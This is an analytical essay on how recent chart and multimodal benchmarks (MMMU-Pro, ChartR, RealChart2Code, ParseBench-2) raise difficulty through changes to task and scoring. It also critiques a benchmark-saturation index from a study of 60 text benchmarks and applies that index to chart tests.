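Chartography is harder than older tests mainly because its charts and questions are harder. Benchmark makers can also make a test harder by changing the task or the scoring. Four benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 did this, three with charts and one with many kinds of images.

### MMMU-Pro: removing shortcuts from an old test

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. The questions come with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures, and usually have four answer options. Some don't require the image. For example, one asks for the five stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure. Llama 3 70B, which can't take images as input, answered correctly by choosing the option that lists the stages in their usual biological order. ChartQA has a similar weakness, since a transcript of the printed text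 is enough to answer most of its questions.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, repaired the test in three steps:

- They gave the questions, without images, to four text-only models, ten times each. If at least three of the models usually got a question right, they dropped it. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.
- They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had little to do with their images.
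- They put each question inside the image, as a screenshot or a photo of a screen, and gave the model no other text.

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Up to ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4% | 55.3% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
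| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

These models each lost 4 to 5 points after filtering, and the gaps between them stayed almost the same. Filtering doesn't seem to have disadvantaged models related to the ones used for screening, since InternVL2-Llama3-76B, which is based on Llama 3, lost only 3.3 points.

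The extra options had a larger effect, and less lucky guessing explains only about half of it. If GPT-4o had known some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its score would have fallen from 64.7% with four options to about 59% with the longer lists. It fell to 54.0%. GPT-4o may have been ruling out weak options in the four-option version, or the new wrong options may have been unusually tempting. Some of the new options could also be defensible answers, which would lower the highest achievable score. The human scores can't show which explanation is right, because nobody took the new version. Yue and colleagues estimated those scores from experts' written solutions to the original questions, and put a mid-scoring expert at 80.8%, down from 82.6%.

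Adding answer options widened GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini from 9 points to 14. Moving the question into the image mostly lowered the scores of weaker open models, and VILA's fell almost to the level of random guessing. The changes left a lot of room for higher scores, but the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed within two points of each other throughout. Ranking them on 1,730 questions would take a gap of about 3.3 points.

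The prompt affected Claude's score more than the extra options did. On the ten-option version, Claude scored 42.7% when prompted to answer directly and 55.0% when prompted to reason first, a difference of 12.3 points. The extra options lowered its score by 8.7 points. The table uses the better prompt for each model.

### ChartR: marking every step

A test that marks only final answers gives full credit to a model that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each chart question into 4 to 10 sub-questions, such as reading off a value or applying a condition. The benchmark has 200 charts and 1,652 questions, about eight per chart, so most of the questions are evidently steps rather than separate problems. Each chart also comes in four altered versions: blurred, noisy, watermarked and with its annotations removed.

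Chen and colleagues tested twelve models and found that reading values was the main bottleneck. They also found errors in early steps that may have carried over into later ones. Accuracy fell sharply on the altered charts, and they attribute the drop to the models' reliance on printed text. This agrees with the earlier experiments on charts without value labels.

According to a summary of *ChartR* on the site Papernotes, most of the models got every step right on fewer than 10% of the questions. A model can score this low and still get most individual steps right. If it gets each of eight independent steps right 75% of the time, it will get all eight right on only about 10% of questions.

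Requiring every step to be right widens the gaps between strong models and narrows those between weak ones. By the same arithmetic, two models that get 90% and 95% of the steps right would complete 43% and 66% of eight-step chains, so a gap of 5 points becomes one of 23. Two models at 50% and 60% would complete 0.4% and 1.7%, a difference too small to detect with 200 charts. If the 10% figure is correct, most of the tested models are still in the range where this marking does little to rank them.

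Marking the steps could also separate two models with the same number of correct final answers, if one of them reaches them by luck more often. Chen and colleagues' main findings cover the models as a group, so they don't show whether this happens. A model can also get a step wrong without relying on luck for its answer. Several ChartMuseum questions are easiest to answer by comparing heights without reading any values, and a model that does this well could fail a step that requires the values.

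Altering a test's images makes it harder but can also make it worse at separating models. *Losing the Plot* (2025) reports results for three models on a different set of charts. On the clean charts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88%, Claude Sonnet 4 76% and GPT-4o 70%. Under heavy random noise, they scored 67%, 68% and 59%, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores halved and Gemini's lead disappeared. Noise can make information in a chart impossible to recover, which lowers the highest achievable score.

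### RealChart2Code: rebuilding the chart

In a chart-to-code test, the model sees a chart and writes a program that draws the same chart. The program has to reproduce every part of the chart, including the layout, labels, colours and data. By late 2025 the best models scored above 90% on ChartMimic, an established test of this kind that mostly uses simple charts.

*RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version built from 1,036 public datasets on Kaggle, a data-science website. Its 1,016 charts combine several panels or chart types. A model has to write a program that rebuilds each chart, once from the image alone (replication) and once with the raw data supplied (reproduction). In another 864 tasks, it has to correct a faulty chart over several turns of conversation. A program that doesn't run scores zero. Otherwise a panel of model judges awards up to two points on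 each of eight criteria, for a maximum of 16.

The table gives the average over the three kinds of task as a share of that maximum, for 8 of the 14 models.

| Model | ChartMimic | RealChart2Code | Replication programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 51% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 51% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 44% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 34% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 33% | 63% |
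| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80% | 23% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69% | 8% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 20% | 4% | 10% |

Thirteen of the 14 models scored 37 to 63 points lower on the new charts than on ChartMimic. The exception, DeepSeek-VL-7B, scored only 20 points on ChartMimic, so it could not fall as far. The two tests use different marking rules, so the drops show only roughly how much harder the new charts are.

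The models' relative scores are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were 0.3 points apart on ChartMimic and are 10 apart here. Gemini 2.5 Flash was behind Qwen3-VL-235B and is now 10 points ahead. At the bottom, the gap between Qwen3-VL-30B and DeepSeek-VL-7B shrank from 49 points to 4. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are tied for first on average, but Gemini 3 Pro is better at replication and Claude Opus 4.5 is better at the other two tasks.

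Much of this new separation comes from programs that crash. On the replication task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.1 points out of 16 and GPT-5.1 averaged 5.7. Counting only the programs that ran, the averages are about 8.3 and 8.0. On ChartMimic, by comparison, 98% of GPT-5.1's programs ran. Unless GPT-5.1's crashes fell on the hardest charts, RealChart2Code separates these two models mostly by how reliably they write long plotting programs, and hardly at all by how well they read charts.

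RealChart2Code reports that the proprietary models made very few syntax errors and mainly failed by plotting data on the wrong axes or with the wrong appearance. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that 29% of GPT-5.1's replication programs didn't run, though programs can also fail for other reasons, such as exceeding the two-minute time limit. Another weakness appeared in the correction tasks, where models fixed the fault they were told about but broke something that had been right.

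### ParseBench-2: checking every value

*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tests software that turns document pages into text and tables. A team at LlamaIndex, which sells such software under the name LlamaParse, released it in April. In the chart section, a system has to write out the data behind the charts on 568 pages, mostly from business documents. The team checked up to ten values per chart rather than complete tables, which they considered too costly and too fragile because chart reading is imprecise.

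By November the company had replaced its old checks with a full data table for each of the 1,025 charts. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old checks covered only 13% of the plotted values and that some had a neighbouring bar's value as the correct answer.

Checking 13% of the values may already have given a fair estimate of how many a system reads correctly, if the team didn't favour easy ones. Full tables are more useful for catching errors that spot checks can't, such as a data series the system made up.

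The team also changed the tolerance. An answer may be off by 1% on charts with printed values. On other charts, it may be off by 1% of the value or 2% of the range of values on the chart, whichever is larger. If a chart's values run from 0 to 100, a bar of 10 and a bar of 90 may each be off by 2, while ChartQA allows 0.5 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Using the same allowance for short and tall bars suits the way people read an axis, since misjudging the height produces the same error on both. Chartography's experts set a range for each chart by hand, whereas this rule needs no judgement about individual charts. Doulcet and colleagues based the 2% on published studies of human reading errors, but did not measure how accurately people read these charts.

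Serious errors cap a page's score. One clearly wrong value limits it to 90 out of 100, even if the other 40 values are right.

The chart scores of systems that appear in both versions show no general fall:

| System | ParseBench, April | ParseBench-2, November |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse Agentic | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| LlamaParse Cost Effective | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 64.8 | 58.0 |
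| Reducto | 57.0 | 89.1 |
| LandingAI | 10.9 | 38.8 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Full tables and the cap make the test stricter, but the new allowance on unlabelled charts is more generous than the old one, which was usually just 1% of the value. The products changed as well. Reducto rose from fourth to first in this table, but its November score is apparently for a mode that works through a page in several steps. Without that mode it scored 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash provides the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it lost 7 points, though with a different prompt. It may also have had an advantage in April, because a Gemini 3 Flash agent had drafted the answer key that people then checked.

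In November, chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6. LlamaParse Agentic Plus (92.6) came first, ahead of Reducto (89.1) and Pulse Ultra 2 (86.8). The best general-purpose models were GPT-5.6 Terra (76.3), Claude Opus 5.5 (74.1) and Gemini 4 Argon (68.2).

This enormous spread partly reflects whether a system writes out chart data at all. Doulcet and colleagues note that several systems only describe the charts unless the user turns on an extra feature. One Reducto model rose from 25.2 to 73.6 with its chart feature on. Some odd results among the general-purpose models probably have the same cause. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 46.7 on charts, 30 points below the older GPT-5.6 Terra, yet it scored 13 points higher than the older model on ordinary tables. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 25 points below Gemini 3 Flash on charts and about the same on tables. The newer models probably tend to summarise a chart where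 the test expects a table, since it would be surprising if they had become so much worse at reading charts. Models lose points on ChartQA in a similar way when they give long answers.

LlamaIndex also has a commercial interest in the ranking, since its product came first in both versions. It set the size of the penalties using its own judgement of how much each error matters. The team tested its chart metric by introducing known errors into correct tables and checking whether the score fell as much as intended. The new metric got 86 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the old one got 27. But the team had used the same kinds of errors to develop the new metric, so it was bound to do well.

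### What the changes cost

RealChart2Code probably needed the most labour. Five expert Python developers wrote the reference programs for its 1,016 charts, and the team inserted the errors for the correction tasks by hand. For ParseBench-2, models proposed the full tables and people approved them, which presumably made full tables affordable after they had seemed too costly in April. The team then looked for mistakes in the answer key by reviewing each system's lowest-scoring pages. This method finds mistakes that lower a system's score but tends to miss those that raise it. MMMU-Pro's team already had questions and answers, so most of their work went into the new options and the photographs.

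MMMU-Pro is also the easiest to mark, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. ParseBench-2 uses a program, which always gives the same output the same score but has to recognise many ways of writing one table. RealChart2Code depends on model judges for most of its criteria. On 600 tasks, the judges' agreement with human experts averaged 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.99 for layout and lowest for colour, at 0.72. All 600 came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the check doesn't show whether the judges are equally fair to other models.

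New and old scores are easiest to compare for MMMU-Pro, because Yue and colleagues ran the same models at each stage and published every result. RealChart2Code reports results for all 14 models on two older tests. These show how the models' ranking changed, but not which of the many differences between the tests caused the change. ParseBench-2 could allow a cleaner comparison than either, because it keeps nearly all of the old pages and its software can still apply the old rules for charts. Scoring the same outputs under both sets of rules would show how much of Reducto's rise came from the new scoring and how much from a better product.

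## Saturation across 60 text benchmarks, and the same index applied to the chart tests

ChartQA stopped ranking the best models after about two years, and its successors have not clearly lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out how common this is and what makes a benchmark last. They used an index of saturation that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. Applying it to the chart tests shows where it works and where it misleads.

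### An earlier count of plateaus

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) had already examined 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only about half had results from three or more dates.

The paper plots the best score over time for the benchmarks with enough data and uses a program to group the 1,079 curves by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed fairly flat before jumping.

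Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because methods stop improving, because researchers lose interest in the benchmark, or because there is no room left to improve. The shape of the curve doesn't show which cause applies. The 241 late jumps also show that scores can rise again after a plateau. The curves track only the best score, so they don't show whether the runner-up was a tenth of a point behind or ten points behind, a gap that Akhtar and colleagues measure.

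### Choosing the 60 benchmarks

The researchers began with 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mention 190 benchmarks. A search of highly cited papers added only two more benchmarks. They then kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and reasonably recent scores for several models. Benchmarks drawn from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them. Finally, they added benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

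Twenty-three researchers recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, size, language and answer format, and a second person reviewed every entry. The benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

The set consists mostly of benchmarks that companies report repeatedly, so the saturated share may be quite different among the many benchmarks that few people use.

### The index, step by step

The index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the $k$-th best, $s_k$, on a benchmark with $n$ questions. Akhtar and colleagues use $k=5$. The calculation has four steps:

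1. Replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores: $\text{SE} = \sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: $R = (s_1 - s_k)/\text{SE}$
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: $\text{index} = \exp(-R^2)$

The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

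The first step is unusual because the ordinary formula uses $n$ itself. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the team worried that the largest ones would get tiny standard errors and therefore always look unsaturated. Taking the square root reduces the effect of size, but it also makes the standard error much larger than the ordinary one, since ChartQA's 2,500 questions, for example, count as only 50.

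The square root makes the index less sensitive to mistakes in $n$. One of the paper's example entries lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, but it has 198. Correcting this raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the "high" range.

### What the study found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. This 11.6-point difference is not statistically significant, since its standard error would be about 13 points even if each age group had contained 30 benchmarks, half of the whole set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reasonably calls the trend suggestive rather than a law of how benchmarks age.

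Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression model that predicts the index from many benchmark properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure appears to come from the same 60 benchmarks used to fit it. A model with many variables can fit so few cases closely without predicting new ones well.

The result for test size has a bigger problem, because size is part of the formula for the index. A benchmark with 500 questions and an index of 0.90 would have an index of 0.35 if it had 50,000 questions and the same scores. Larger benchmarks would therefore tend to look less saturated even if their top models were no further apart. A fairer check would be whether the gaps between top models, in percentage points, are wider on larger benchmarks.

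Popularity mattered little once the team accounted for age. The correlation between citations and the index was 0.22 and not significant, and the correlation with how often developers report a benchmark was 0.05. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of tuning models against the same test makes the models' scores converge, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

### Safeguards that made no clear difference

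Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list private test sets first among things that do not prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether keeping a test set private protects strongly against saturation or not at all. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from 7% to 93%.

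In another example from the chart tests, Mercor's unpublished CharXiv-style questions lowered scores but left four of five models within 0.2 points of each other. Keeping questions unpublished can still be worthwhile because it makes leaked answers less likely, even if it doesn't spread out the leading models' scores.

The evidence on answer format is better but still limited. The study compared 28 benchmarks where models choose from fixed answers with 31 where they write their own, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. With groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is about 26 percentage points, so a fairly large effect could go unnoticed. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

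Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Two of the paper's examples, ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles that models receive as text) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult language tasks), were still unsaturated despite long use. The paper's abstract presents the advantage of expert writing as a finding, but the main text says only that expert writing "may improve robustness" and that age is still a confounder. Crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, so there may be few of similar age to compare with expert-written ones.

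The study also found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, than among the other 20. Those 40 were nearly two years older on average. Faults may speed up saturation, but people have also had more time to find faults in older benchmarks.

### The same index for the chart tests

Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks with images, so the figures below are new calculations using their formula. The ChartQA scores are the three highest that LLM Stats lists. The scores for the other tests are the top five at each test's release, from Tang and colleagues for ChartMuseum, Surge AI for Chartography, and Masry and colleagues for ChartQAPro (with step-by-step reasoning).

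For ChartQA, the first score is 90.8% and the third is 89.5%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.908 \times 0.092 + 0.895 \times 0.105}{50}} = 0.060$$

or 6.0 points. The gap of 1.3 points is 0.22 standard errors, so the index is $\exp(-0.22^2)$, or 0.95.

| Test | Questions | First score | Last score used | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, top three | 2,500 | 90.8% | 89.5% | 0.95 | 1.5 |
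| ChartMuseum, top five | 1,000 | 63.0% | 60.3% | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Chartography, top five | 100 | 45.0% | 34.0% | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| ChartQAPro, top five | 1,948 | 55.8% | 37.2% | 0.04 | 11.9 |

The last column uses the full number of questions. In the first three rows the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, so the overall scores don't reliably separate the first result from the last.

ChartQA and ChartMuseum have the same index value, although the best models had little room left to improve on ChartQA and were 30 points below the human score on ChartMuseum. Readers therefore can't tell from the index alone whether a test is solved or is still hard, with the leading models tied.

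Chartography's index is high mainly because it has so few questions. The same scores on 2,500 questions would give an index of 0.28. A higher index makes sense for a small test, because an 11-point gap on 100 questions can easily be due to chance. But "high saturation" is a misleading label for a test on which the best model fails more than half the tasks.

### How the list of models changes the result

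ChartQAPro's very low index is weak evidence about the best models of the time. The ChartQAPro team tested only four proprietary models, so the fifth-ranked model was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model 18.6 points behind the leader. The index is 0.17 for the top four models, 0.42 for the top three and 0.96 for the top two.

Small changes to the other lists matter too:

| Test | Change to the list | Index before | Index after |
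|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Add Kimi K2.5 (93.7%) | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| ChartMuseum | Count Claude 3.7 Sonnet once | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Chartography | Count GPT-5.6 Sol once | 0.77 | 0.67 |

ChartMuseum's top five include Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. If the two versions count as one model, fifth place goes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 54.4%, and saturation drops from very high to moderate. Chartography's top five likewise include GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. Either way of counting is valid, but a study that compares benchmarks should use the same one throughout.

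The index counts every gap between listed scores as a difference between models, even when the gap may come from different testing conditions, as with Kimi K2.5's lead on ChartQA.

The index can also fall as models improve. On Surge AI's Chartography leaderboard, it fell from 0.77 at release to 0.24 in late 2026, when the top five scores ranged from 46.2% to 71.6%. The newest models had pulled away from the rest, but the top three were still close together, and the index for those three alone is 0.94.

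ChartQAPro's saturation index, by contrast, rose from 0.04 to 0.69 in ten months. The later figure uses the five highest scores in ByteDance's February 2026 comparison. The test did lose much of its ability to separate the leading models in that time, but part of the increase comes from a stronger fifth-place model.

Akhtar and colleagues chose five models as a compromise. They argue that using fewer would make the index unstable, while using more would mix older models with the leaders. They also acknowledge that leaderboards can be out of date and combine scores from different testing set-ups. Most of the benchmarks in their data had scores for about five to seven recent, strong models, so cases as extreme as ChartQAPro may be rare among them.

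### How stable the labels are

The paper tests how much the results depend on $k$ and on $\alpha$, the exponent in the first step. The rank correlation measures how closely the benchmarks keep their order, with 1 meaning the order is identical.

| Comparison with the standard settings | Rank correlation | Benchmarks with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
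| $\alpha=0$ instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| $\alpha=1$ instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the order of the benchmarks is stable, and the correlations support this, but the labels are much less stable. Fewer than half of the benchmarks keep the same label when the number of models changes from five to three, and fewer than a quarter do when the exponent changes.

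The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends on these labels. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary standard error, which raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$ for the same scores. An index just below 0.9 then falls below 0.7 on any benchmark with at least 12 questions, so only the 14 benchmarks in the top category could still count as high or very high.

According to the paper, most label changes are to a neighbouring category. Some are much bigger. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92 with the standard settings and 0.14 with $\alpha=1$, so its label changes from very high saturation to low.

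With $\alpha=0$, every benchmark counts as having a single question, and the standard errors become so large that nearly all of them should move into the top category. This would explain the 23.3% in the table, since 14 of the 60 benchmarks were already in that category.

The categories don't match the usual test of significance either. A gap is usually called significant at 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Using all 2,500 ChartQA questions lowers the index from 0.95 (very high saturation) to 0.09 (low), but the gap is not significant at either value.

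LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has the opposite problem. Its index of 0.77 puts it among the 29 saturated benchmarks, but even a comparison of overall scores separates its first and fifth models. They are 3.9 points apart on 1,000 questions, which is 2.9 ordinary standard errors.

Differences in prompts or marking between teams are a better argument for the larger standard errors than the one in the paper. The ordinary formula covers only the choice of questions, but leaderboards often combine results from different teams, and these differences don't shrink as a test gets longer. On ChartQA, they moved one small model's score by three to eight points, so the index's standard error of 6.0 points is not absurd for scores from different sources. But the square root of the number of questions doesn't measure these differences, so it is a coincidence that the index gives a figure of similar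 size.

### Solved, stuck or ambiguous

Akhtar and colleagues put ties well below the ceiling in a separate category, stagnation, to answer the objection that the index can't distinguish a solved test from a hard one. In their slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a plateau that a new kind of model can end.

The index doesn't capture this distinction, though, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. The paper describes it as stagnated but still counts it among the 29, and doesn't say how many of the others are also stagnated.

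*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plots the saturation index against the best score for different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Saturation varied among the question-answering benchmarks, and two of the more ambiguous ones, Natural Questions and QuAC, were highly saturated with middling top scores.

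Majumdar suggests that the lower plateaus may be real ceilings. Some tasks don't give a model enough information to determine the expected answer. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about that answer before anyone sees the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part that the input removes, the highest achievable reliability is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

This is 1 for arithmetic, where the question determines the answer, and lower for creative writing, where the preferred answer also depends on the reader's taste. On this view, a writing benchmark can be saturated well below 100%. A simpler explanation, which the plot can't rule out, is that current models share a weakness in writing.

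ChartQAPro's plateau near 72% raises the same question, and the index can't settle it.

### How well the data support the advice

Akhtar and colleagues end with four recommendations for people who make benchmarks.

The first is to measure more finely, with larger or harder tests and separate scores for different skills. Larger tests detect smaller gaps, but this follows from the standard error formula, not from the results on the 60 benchmarks. With about 4,000 questions, ChartQA's 1.3-point gap between first and third place would be statistically significant, but the ranking still wouldn't be useful, because changing the prompt can move a score by more than that. Separate scores would have helped more on ChartQA, because the harder half of the test stayed informative for longer than the average score did.

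The second is to refresh the questions regularly. The study has little evidence for this because it didn't record which benchmarks get new questions. It mentions Dynabench, BIG-Bench and HELM as having features that may help against saturation, but none of them is among the 60, and BIG-Bench was excluded for lack of suitable leaderboard data. Two of the 60 that do get new questions, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, have indices of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions make it harder to succeed by memorising answers, but these two examples don't suggest that they keep the best models' scores apart.

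The third is to publish margins of error and the spread of the top scores. The reason for this doesn't depend on the regression, since readers can't judge a one-point lead without a margin of error. Akhtar and colleagues think it matters especially in regulation, where officials may be unable to update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They also propose a live monitor of saturation and say its main limitation is the quality of leaderboard data. That limitation is serious, since one duplicate entry changed ChartMuseum's index from 0.62 to 0.95. Publishing results for each question, as Wang recommends, would be more useful.

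The fourth is to decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. This is sensible, but the study doesn't compare benchmarks that have such rules with benchmarks that don't. A rule based on the index alone would also have worked badly for the chart tests. A cut-off of 0.7 would have retired ChartMuseum and Chartography on the day they came out, but the best scores on both have since risen by more than 20 points.

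A better rule would call a benchmark saturated only if the leading models stay tied over several releases in question-by-question comparisons and an audit shows that few of their remaining errors are real. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter. ChartQA, for example, still separates Qwen's smallest models from its larger ones.
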